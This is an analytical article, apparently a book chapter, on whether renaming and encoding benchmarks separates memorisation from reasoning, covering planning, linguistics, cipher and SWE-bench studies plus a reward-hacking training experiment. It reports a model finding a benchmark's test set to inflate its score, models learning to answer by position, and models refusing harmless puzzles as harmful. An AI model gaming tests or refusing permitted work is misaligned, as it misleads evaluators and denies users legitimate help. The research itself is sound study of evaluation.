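| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack a from b | feast a from b |
| 2 | put down a | succumb a |
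| 3 | pick up b | attack b |
| 4 | stack b on a | overcome b from a |

The substitution leaves the structure of the rules unchanged. Unstacking a from b requires that a is on b, a is clear and the hand is empty, so the renamed action, feasting a from b, requires "a craves b", "province a" and "harmony".

An ordinary planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does equally well on the original and renamed problems. This confirms that the renamed problem has the same solutions and needs no more search. But the planner is a weaker control for difficulty than random search is for shifted functions, because strange wording makes problems harder for a language model but not for the planner.

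### From near zero to near parity

For two years, models almost always failed on Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that without a worked example, the best conventional model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. Even with a worked example, no conventional model reached 5% on the renamed problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Because the fixed Mystery vocabulary might have leaked into its training data, the researchers also tested it on a version with new random strings, where it solved 37.3%. That version also replaced the English descriptions with a formal planning language, so the strings may not account for the whole drop.

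In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the comparison on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains and replaced all names with random strings. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, whereas the earlier ones had at most five. The table gives the number of tasks solved and includes Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program, for comparison.

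| Solver | All 360 tasks, original names | All 360 tasks, random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, original names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks after the renaming, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Each model had one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks, such as Gemini 3 Pro's gain on Blocksworld, may be due to chance. The strongest of these models can plan almost as well without the original names.

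### Why renaming can lower a score

A model may lose points because the familiar names had helped it guess, or because it now has to keep track of what each strange name stands for. Even rare mix-ups add up over a long plan. The longest optimal plans in the 600 original problems have 16 steps, and a model that plans perfectly but confuses a name in one step out of fifty would get only 72% of those plans right (0.98¹⁶).

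Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while leaving the optimal plans unchanged. The language model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. The malformed actions look like failures to keep track of the new names, but the rule-breaking ones could come from either that or faulty planning.

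One control is to give the model the translation. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation of the Mystery terms in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% when the plain names were used, so finding out what the words meant was not its only difficulty. But even a large gain would have been hard to interpret, because the translation also restores the familiar words. The gain could have come from easier decoding or from the associations that the renaming was meant to remove.

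The choice of substitute names affects accuracy too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested different sets of names on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whose accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.47. The model did worst when the new names formed a coherent story of their own, such as gardening or legal proceedings, and better when the names were unrelated to one another. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) renamed the symbols in the rules of 35 games and also found that dictionary words lowered scores more than random strings did. Misleading words can even trigger refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any Mystery Blocksworld questions, saying that doing so would be harmful.

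Random search did about equally well on all instances of a BBOB function. In these planning tests, by contrast, instances that are identical to a planning program can differ enormously in difficulty for a language model. A test with a single set of names, like Mystery Blocksworld, therefore partly measures how well the model handles those names.

Models read text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so replacing a word with a random string often turns one token into several. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) found that ChatGPT reasoned better with short labels such as "r1" than with garbled letters. However, the number of tokens is not always the main problem. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict the result of programs whose keywords were unfamiliar symbols.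 Switching to single-token symbols took accuracy from 8.4% to 7.0%.

Decoding can also use up the model's reasoning allowance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026), which builds a planning system around a language model, reports that Qwen3-32B needed a larger allowance for the Mystery names. If a model reaches its token limit before it finishes a plan, its failure is weak evidence of whether it relied on a shortcut.

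### Respelling a language without breaking its grammar

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) substitutes letters instead of words. Its 82 problems come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver must work out the rules and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned Welsh in training can solve a Welsh problem without working out the rules. To prevent this, Khouja and colleagues respelled each language in up to six random ways, replacing every letter, or group of letters that stands for one sound, with another from the same language.

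The replacement must preserve the pattern the solver is looking for. In one problem, the Turkish suffix for "without" depends on the last vowel before it. It is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. So *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz* and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. The two vowels in each pair share a lip shape and tongue position, and the suffix takes its vowel from the same pair.

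A valid respelling replaces vowels in pairs. If e and i become o and u, o and u become a and ı, a and ı become ö and ü, and ö and ü become e and i, then *evsiz* turns into *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* into *tızsız*. The benchmark can change consonants too. The new words look unlike Turkish, but the suffix still matches the vowel before it. Swapping only i and o would also be reversible, but it would turn *evsiz* into *evsoz*. The suffix -soz would then follow e or o, which are not a pair. Khouja and colleagues warn that such a change could make a problem much harder or even unsolvable. As with the random reassignment of a function's values, a reversible transformation can still remove what makes a problem solvable. They therefore wrote a separate set of permitted replacements for each problem.

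The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, while GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled ones, at 0.48. Knowledge of the languages seems to account for part of this drop. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the originals, sometimes by translating directly into Welsh, but only 0.02 on the respelled versions. On the harder problems, the drops were larger for languages with more speakers, which models have probably seen more of. A comparable drop appeared on five problems that were unpublished at the time, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation.

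Other checks suggest that unfamiliar spelling lowers scores. In a randomised trial of 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7 points lower with the respelled versions. On the same six problems, reasoning models lost 5.8 points, and all models together lost 8.6. Unfamiliar spelling could therefore explain the reasoning models' entire drop on these problems. If it lowered scores by 5.7 points on all 82 problems, it would account for about half of the fall from 0.59 to 0.48, but nobody has measured its effect on people for the harder ones.

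Khouja and colleagues' test of tokenisation is less conclusive than they suggest. They split the foreign words into smaller pieces for a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B.

| How the model reads the foreign words | Original | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| With a dash between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One letter at a time | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

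Splitting the words did not raise the scores on respelled problems, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that something else causes the drop from the original problems. But splitting lowered the scores on the originals to about the level of the respelled versions, which removed most of the drop. This could mean that much of the original advantage came from reading whole, familiar chunks, or that splitting stopped the model from recognising the language. All the scores were below 0.09, too low for the experiment to settle the matter.

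### A cipher with nothing to decode

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of strange text from the ability to use a substitution by comparing a cipher that can be decoded with one that cannot. It studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt. The invertible cipher swaps tokens within a chosen set according to a fixed key, so "school" might become "apple" every time. The non-invertible cipher replaces each occurrence of "school" with a new random token from the same set.

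An invented example with product reviews shows the difference. The model sees the first two reviews with their labels and has to label the third.

| Original review | Label | Invertible cipher | Non-invertible cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| great phone, great price | positive | table phone, table price | river phone, seven price |
| awful battery | negative | seven battery | table battery |
| great screen | ? | table screen | green screen |

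With the invertible cipher, "table" has appeared only in a positive review, so "positive" is a reasonable answer, but with the non-invertible cipher the replaced words carry no information about the label. Both ciphers change the same words, and the resulting texts look equally odd. Both also replace each changed token with a single token of similar frequency on Wikipedia, so neither longer strings nor rarer words should explain a difference in results between them.

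The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 worked examples, first for the non-invertible cipher and then for the invertible one. The model must judge whether a review is positive in SST-2 and Amazon, choose the best continuation of a text in HellaSwag, and identify what a pronoun refers to in WinoGrande. Random guessing gets about 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others.

| Dataset and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
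|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

On the Amazon reviews, Llama scored 64.7% with the non-invertible cipher, about 15 points above guessing, because the cipher left some words unchanged. Using a fixed key raised the score by another 7.6 points. With 50 worked examples instead of 20, this gain rose to 10.1 points, as expected if the model was learning the key from the examples. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama scored higher on both ciphers but did not gain more from the fixed key.

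The gains on the two review datasets are consistent, but they do not require decoding. A model can learn that "table" goes with positive reviews without working out that it stands for "great". Fang and colleagues also found that, after several substitutions, Llama's internal predictions began to rank the substitute above the original word. They take this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher. Simple repetition might have the same effect, because only the invertible cipher uses the same substitute for a word each time.

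The gap between the two ciphers also doesn't show how much the substitution lowers scores overall. Measuring that requires comparing scores on the original text and the invertible version, and the difference would again mix lost familiarity with the difficulty of decoding. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their ciphers make tasks inherently harder, so they don't take the small gains as evidence that in-context learning is weak.

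The same control does not work for planning problems, because no valid plan would exist if "attack" stood for a different action each time it appeared. The nearest substitute is a glossary in the prompt, but that brings the familiar words back.

### Encoding for the sake of difficulty

Some benchmark designers use encodings to make a test harder. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) joins two to thirteen tasks into one long problem and encodes some of these problems. The encoder first adds 7,813 characters of invented user preferences unrelated to the task. It then replaces every word, number and symbol with a three-letter string in angle brackets, so that "bottle" might become "<AvY>". The prompt includes the dictionary, but some strings differ only in capitalisation, and the longest problems require more than 10,000 look-ups.

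The best of three models, GPT-5.5, scored 43.3% on the 30 test problems. Readers can't tell from this score how much the encoding lowered it, or whether the substitution or the irrelevant text had the larger effect, because every encoded problem has both. Separating the two effects would take four versions of each problem: plain, with irrelevant text, with substituted symbols, and with both. The models could also run code, and a short program can do all the look-ups, so the substitution might add almost no difficulty for a model that writes one.

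Four of the seven longest problems are encoded. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved one of the seven, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none. Claude's response to each of the four encoded problems ended with a refusal, which Swayne attributes to overly cautious safeguards, so those failures do not measure its ability to decode or reason.

Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, tried to make old tests useful again after models had come close to perfect scores. They combined two multiple-choice questions into one, or added obviously wrong options, such as city names in a biology test, rather than substituting symbols. Going from 4 to 10 options lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value. Pairing questions often lowered scores much more, but training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions from another subject recovered part of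 the loss, so some of it came from the unfamiliar format. Such a test can rank strong models that all score near 100% on the original. But because the changes were chosen to lower scores, a drop is not evidence that a model had used a shortcut on the original test.

### When the model recovers the original

A strong enough model may be able to undo any substitution that an evaluator can undo. With one set of random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the problem as Blocksworld and mapped the strings to the usual actions. It needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other sets of names. These strings were easier to decode than words with meanings of their own, even though random strings seem the most thorough disguise. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* suggests that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data.

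Corrêa and colleagues found the same in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified four of the eight renamed domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never the other four. Recognising a domain did not visibly help it. After renaming, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. The tasks were new, so it could recall a general strategy, such as first moving every block to the table, but not a stored answer.

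Decoding would do more damage to a published test whose questions never change, because the model could recall the answer and translate it into the new symbols. The same could happen with renamed files and functions in a code repository. If a model decodes well, a drop in its score is less likely to come from the decoding itself, but the model can also more easily recall what it has memorised. New problems, like those of Corrêa and colleagues, have no memorised answer to recall, even if the model decodes the symbols.

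A model with web access may not need to have memorised a benchmark's test items, because it can search for them. Swayne cites a case in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a benchmark's test set and used it to inflate its score. Relay-Bench keeps its 30 test problems private for this reason, and the encoding adds little to that protection.

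## SWE-bench with renamed files and functions

Renaming should help most on a public test that never changes, because a model may have memorised the answers along with the original names. SWE-bench Verified is such a test, with 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects such as the web framework Django. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used their tool SchrodingerRepo to disguise these projects, and all four models they tested solved fewer problems. They take this as a sign that the models had partly relied on memorised features of the code. The drop is real, but their check on whether the disguise also makes the problems harder is too small to be conclusive.

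### 500 bugs and their tests

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands) gets the issue and the project's repository (its full set of files) as it was before the fix. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on the old code and are used to check whether the agent's changes broke something else.

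OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench and kept the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. One reason is faulty tests. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible because of flaws in the tests or the task description. In a task from the code checker pylint, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

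The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not requested in the issue, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the set. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developers' fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers.

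Later scores are also suspiciously high. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 2026. It therefore failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found badly flawed. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, and a good model can sometimes guess a hidden name from a project's conventions, but memorisation would explain the result more easily.

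Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for memorisation by comparing similar tasks. They gave models an issue and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified, but no model got above 53% on issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. In another test, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and had models write them again. Claude 4 Opus's output shared 34.9% of its five-token sequences with the developers' version. The overlap was 18.2% for mostly newer issues from the same projects, so general familiarity with those projects cannot explain all of the 34.9%.

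Chen and colleagues ran their own recall test, in which experts revealed each issue piece by piece and recorded what a model could add. For every model, they found evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled details of the actual fix or its tests. The 65% figure is weaker evidence because it includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function. Somebody who knows Django well could often do that without having seen the issue.

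According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens the set for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Disguising the old tasks has the advantage of not requiring anyone to collect new issues, but it keeps the faulty tests.

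### Four ways to disguise a repository

SchrodingerRepo can reword the issue, rename the project's files and code, reorder the definitions within a file, and rewrite code near the bug. It can apply these changes separately or together.

One language model paraphrases the issue, a second checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. Paraphrasing has no exact inverse, because many different originals could lead to the same paraphrase.

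The renaming does have one. The tool collects the names that belong to the project, leaving out Python's own words and the names of outside libraries. It splits each name into parts and uses a seed to choose a plausible substitute for each part. Django's class `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database results, becomes `LedgerSuite`, because `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`. `Query` also becomes `Ledger` in other names. Capital letters and underscores stay where they were, so a class name still looks like a class name. The table shows this example and three names from a Django task that Chen and colleagues describe in detail.

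| In the real repository | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| `QuerySet` | `LedgerSuite` |
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
| `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

A translator between the agent and the real files handles the renaming without changing the files. Suppose the agent searches for the class with the command `grep -rn "LedgerSuite" .`. The translator leaves `grep` alone, turns `LedgerSuite` back into `QuerySet` and runs the search on the real files. It then replaces the original names in the output with their substitutes before the agent gets it. The agent's edits go through the same translation, so the usual tests can grade them. The translation requires a one-to-one renaming, in which no two words share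 a substitute.

Reordering changes the files themselves. It shuffles functions and classes within a file, and methods within a class, but keeps any order that Python needs. For example, if a function's default value uses a constant from another definition, that definition must come first. A shuffle could be undone with a record of the old order, but SchrodingerRepo does not translate between the two orders while the agent works. For the last change, a language model rewrites the code closest to the bug in a different form that should behave the same.

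A rewritten repository might contain new bugs, or the rewriting model might fix the original one by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the test suite on every reordered or rewritten version and kept it only if it met two conditions:

Pass_to_Pass = 1
Fail_to_Pass = 0

All the tests that passed on the original code must still pass, and the tests for the bug must still fail. This confirms the bug is still there, although the code could behave differently in ways that no test covers. Reviewers also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change.

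Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote only code connected with the developers' fix, to save computation. This makes unusual-looking code a new clue to where the bug is. Nothing suggests that the agents used this clue, but a model trained on such repositories could learn to.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Every agent used the same simple program, mini-swe-agent, with at most 250 actions per task. Chen and colleagues made three versions of each transformed task from different seeds and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. They ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on only the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest evidence of leakage.

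| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Renaming lowered scores the most. On its own it produced DeepSeek's entire drop, 7.4 of GPT 5.1's 8.4 points and more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's 11.2. The comparison is somewhat biased towards showing a larger effect for renaming, because renaming covered the whole repository and the changes to order and form covered only a few files. Rewording the issue made little or no difference, so the models did not depend on its exact wording.

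The agents also took more actions. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20 actions per task, and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 100. More than 80% of the extra actions in both models were exploration, such as listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments, rather than editing or testing. This is consistent with the relevant code being harder to find. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of exploration in ordinary runs, because if that share was also about 80%, the agents could simply have been doing more of everything.

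In the Django task from the table of names, the framework generates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for a field named FOO, and overwrites any method of that name that a developer has written. With the original names, the agent searched for the method in the right folder almost at once and finished after 37 actions. With the new names, it first explored the whole repository and needed 217 actions, but arrived at the same fix. The limit was 250 actions, so a slightly longer run would have failed because of the extra exploration alone.

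Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more, such as DeepSeek, lose less performance. Gemini does not fit this well, because it took about as many actions as DeepSeek but had the largest drop. However, its tasks were also the most likely to have leaked.

None of these were the strongest models of their time, and two of them did far worse than they could have. With the same agent program, Vals AI measured 73.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 69.8% for GPT 5.1 on the original tasks. Its runs used about 1.8 million tokens per task, while Chen and colleagues' runs used about 67,000 and 180,000. A model that stops after eleven actions may depend much more on knowing where to look than one that keeps searching. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiments, the strongest model also lost much less from renaming than weaker ones did. The drops here are therefore a poor guide to how much Claude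 Opus 5 or its successors would lose.

### What memory can survive a renaming

The drop could understate how much the models had memorised. The fix that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` at the end of `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern for valid usernames. Renaming doesn't change this pattern, so a model that remembers the fix could still recognise the pattern and make the same change. Rewriting the code might hide the pattern, but the tests would still require the same behaviour.

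An agent may also recognise the project, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the renamed planning domains. Imported libraries keep their names, and a project such as Django has a distinctive structure. Fresh seeds prevent a model from memorising the new names, but they don't remove what it already knows about the original code.

### Names that tell the reader something

The drop could also overstate the role of memory, because renaming would slow down even a developer who had memorised nothing. The name `QuerySet` suggests a set of query results, which could help a developer who had never seen Django find the right file. `LedgerSuite` would mislead the same developer, because it suggests accounting software.

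In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much models rely on names. They had GPT-4o summarise Python classes and scored how well the summaries captured what the code was for. The score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 when they obscured the names. In one case, the model correctly described a game of Minesweeper with the original names, but only listed updates to a grid when they were obscured. Using the name `MinesweeperGame` is hardly a shortcut when the task is to say what the code is for. On solutions to programming competitions, where most names are already only one or two letters long, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

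Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which does not depend on the names. Accuracy still fell after renaming, by an amount that varied with the new names. On 96 competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick was right 80.2% of the time with the original names and 75.5% with names that implied the wrong behaviour. It scored 65.3% with placeholders such as `var1`, 63.9% with medical terms and 56.4% with strings of lookalike characters. Those strings would be hard for anyone to read, so at least some of that loss is probably due to added difficulty, much as the choice of substitute words affected models in Mystery Blocksworld.

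A further experiment gives more direct evidence of memorisation. Le and colleagues changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. Llama did so on nine competition programs with the original names, five with the lookalike strings and three with the misleading names. Difficulty is unlikely to explain why a model would give the old output, so familiar names do seem to help it retrieve stored answers. But Llama did this on at most nine of the 96 programs, and two of the other models hardly ever did.

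Renaming the files and functions in a repository simultaneously makes it harder for an agent to use the ordinary meanings of words, general knowledge of the project and memory of a particular fix. Remembering the fix is clearly a shortcut and understanding the words clearly isn't, while general knowledge of a project such as Django falls somewhere in between. That knowledge is useful to anyone who works on Django, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a company's private code.

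The translation may itself cause some failures. A search for part of a name, such as `Ledg`, might find nothing because the real files contain `Query`. New functions could also end up with the wrong names. In the pylint task, an agent could guess the name `get_annotation` from a neighbouring function called `get_visibility`. If the agent sees a renamed version of that neighbour, it will follow the new wording, and the translator restores only names that have already come up during the run. The hidden test could then reject a correct fix because of the function's name.

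### Nineteen issues out of 110

To check whether renaming itself makes the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues used issues that the model could not have seen in training. Renaming should lower the score on these issues if it adds difficulty, but leave it unchanged if it only blocks memorised answers. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, likewise calls a benchmark newer than the training data the decisive control for memorisation. It instead compared projects by their popularity on GitHub, a weak substitute because every project in SWE-bench Verified is popular.

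The new issues came from SWE-rebench, which regularly adds tasks and tracks contamination by each model's release date, according to Nebius' *SWE-rebench*. Chen and colleagues used its 110 tasks for March 2026 and tested only GPT-5.4-mini. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, covered the model's release on 17 March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. The dates look sound, since even an issue from the first days of March would be six months newer than the cutoff.

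GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 tasks (17.27%) with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues conclude that SchrodingerRepo does not make tasks harder to solve.

The result does rule out a large effect. If the model had lost 11.2 percentage points, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved about 12 fewer issues than the 19 it did. But the relative loss is the fairer comparison, because a disguise can only make a model fail tasks that it would otherwise have solved. The fall from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified is a relative loss of about 24%. Even if all of that loss came from added difficulty, the model would be expected to solve 14 or 15 of the new issues instead of 19.

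Chance could easily hide a difference that small. Suppose the model solved five issues only with the original names and another five only with the new ones. The net change would be zero, with a standard error of about √10, or 3.2 issues, so a true loss of six issues would still be compatible with the result. If fewer issues had switched, the estimate would be more precise, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many switched.

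The new issues were also much harder for this model, and the few it solved may have been unusually simple. If an error message identifies the faulty line, the names of the surrounding files hardly matter. The 19 successes may therefore be weak evidence about the SWE-bench Verified tasks that an agent solves only after exploring the project.

The number of actions is better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. Renaming raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new issues. If the new names were simply confusing, one would expect a larger increase on the new issues too. Chen and colleagues add that the increase was greater in well-known, long-established projects. This suggests that familiarity matters, but it could be familiarity with the project rather than memory of a fix, because much of the code around even a new issue can be in the training data.

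### A control that could tell the explanations apart

A stronger control would need more issues. With about 500, a 24% loss would be roughly three standard errors, provided the model solved the same share of them and the same share switched. Enough issues may not be hard to find. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks in monthly batches, and any issue from after August 2025 would do for GPT-5.4-mini. The issues should also be about as easy for the model as those in SWE-bench Verified, so that it has a similar share of successes to lose.

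The issues should come from both familiar and unfamiliar projects. Liang and colleagues separated new issues in SWE-bench's own projects from issues in other projects, though they did not rename anything. Renaming the code for both groups, and for SWE-bench's original issues, would help to distinguish the possible causes, because each would lower scores in different groups.

| Cause of the drop | Old issues, familiar projects | New issues, familiar projects | New issues, unfamiliar projects |
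|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of particular fixes | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Knowledge of the project | Loss | Loss | No loss |
| Less informative names or harder reading | Loss | Loss | Loss |

The causes probably occur together, so the size of each loss would matter more than whether there is one. The unfamiliar projects would have to be private or newer than the training data. Their original names would also have to be as informative as Django's, or renaming them would remove less information.

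Comparing different kinds of new names could separate the effect of a name's meaning from the effect of its familiarity. `QuerySet` might become `ResultCollection` in one version, `LedgerSuite` in another and `Class17` in a third. All three hide the familiar name, but only `ResultCollection` describes what the class does. If `ResultCollection` lowered the score as much as `LedgerSuite`, the model would have been relying on the familiar name itself. If `ResultCollection` lowered it much less, most of the loss with `LedgerSuite` would come from the misleading meaning. Developers who do not know the project could work on the same versions, as people did in Khouja and colleagues' trial with respelled languages, to show how much the new names slow down someone who cannot rely on memory.

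## Training and tuning against a fixed or a randomised test

The renamed repositories tested finished models. A fixed regularity can do more damage earlier, when developers train a model on a benchmark or tune the software around the model, because a shortcut that exploits the regularity then earns a reward on item after item. Selection on centred functions had kept biased optimiser code in the same way. Three 2026 studies of language models compared fixed and randomised tests. One randomised the training questions, another the grader, and the third the files that an agent has to search.

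### Training with the answer always at A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the three wrong options for each question, based on common mistakes. The researchers trained ten open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 1,266 of these questions, once with the correct option always at A and once with the options shuffled. The final test used 135 other questions with the correct option in a random position.

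The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The program gave points for the required format and the correct letter, but not for the reasoning. The rewards were all correct, because A was the right option every time.

After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% on the test and chose A for 33% of the questions. After training with the answer always at A, it scored 26% and chose A for 99%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 82% to 31%, while its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. A model that chose A for 94% of the questions regardless of the content of the options, and answered the rest correctly, would score about 30% (0.94 × 0.25 + 0.06), so the preference for A alone can explain Llama's low score.

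The larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy. Size can't fully explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B held up worse than some smaller models. The order of training may have mattered too. In the first stage, the models had to give a letter with no written reasoning. A model that can't do the arithmetic without writing it out has to guess, and guessing A was always rewarded. Models that could reason from the start might have learned the habit of answering A less easily. The shuffled group went through the same stages, so the comparison between the groups is still fair.

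The models could still do arithmetic after the training. One test question gives the prices of three juice boxes and asks how much more box C costs than box B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, but answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. For this model, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer found it on 19% of the questions, while a language model acting as judge found it on 66%.

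The judge seems to count decoupling more readily than the number check does. For the smallest Qwen model, even after shuffled training, the rate of decoupling was 22% of questions by the judge and 1.5% by the number check. But for Qwen2.5-3B the judge's figure after shuffled training was only 6%, so a general tendency to over-report cannot explain most of the rise to 66%. By either measure, the model could still solve many of the problems it got wrong on the test. Its low score on shuffled options therefore understates its mathematical ability, while a perfect score on the always-A questions would overstate it.

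The habit also spread to other questions. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after always-A training and 27% after shuffled training. In a question about choosing a career, it picked "earning money by killing people" in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. Swapping the two options showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

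Mishra and colleagues then gave the always-A models 200 more training steps on shuffled options, which only partly repaired the damage. In Qwen2.5-3B, decoupling almost disappeared. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the 1.5B model still picked the murderous career in 70% of samples when that career was option A. Longer training might have removed more of the habit, but a developer who checked only the mathematics test could still miss what remained.

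### A rule about trains or a list of trains

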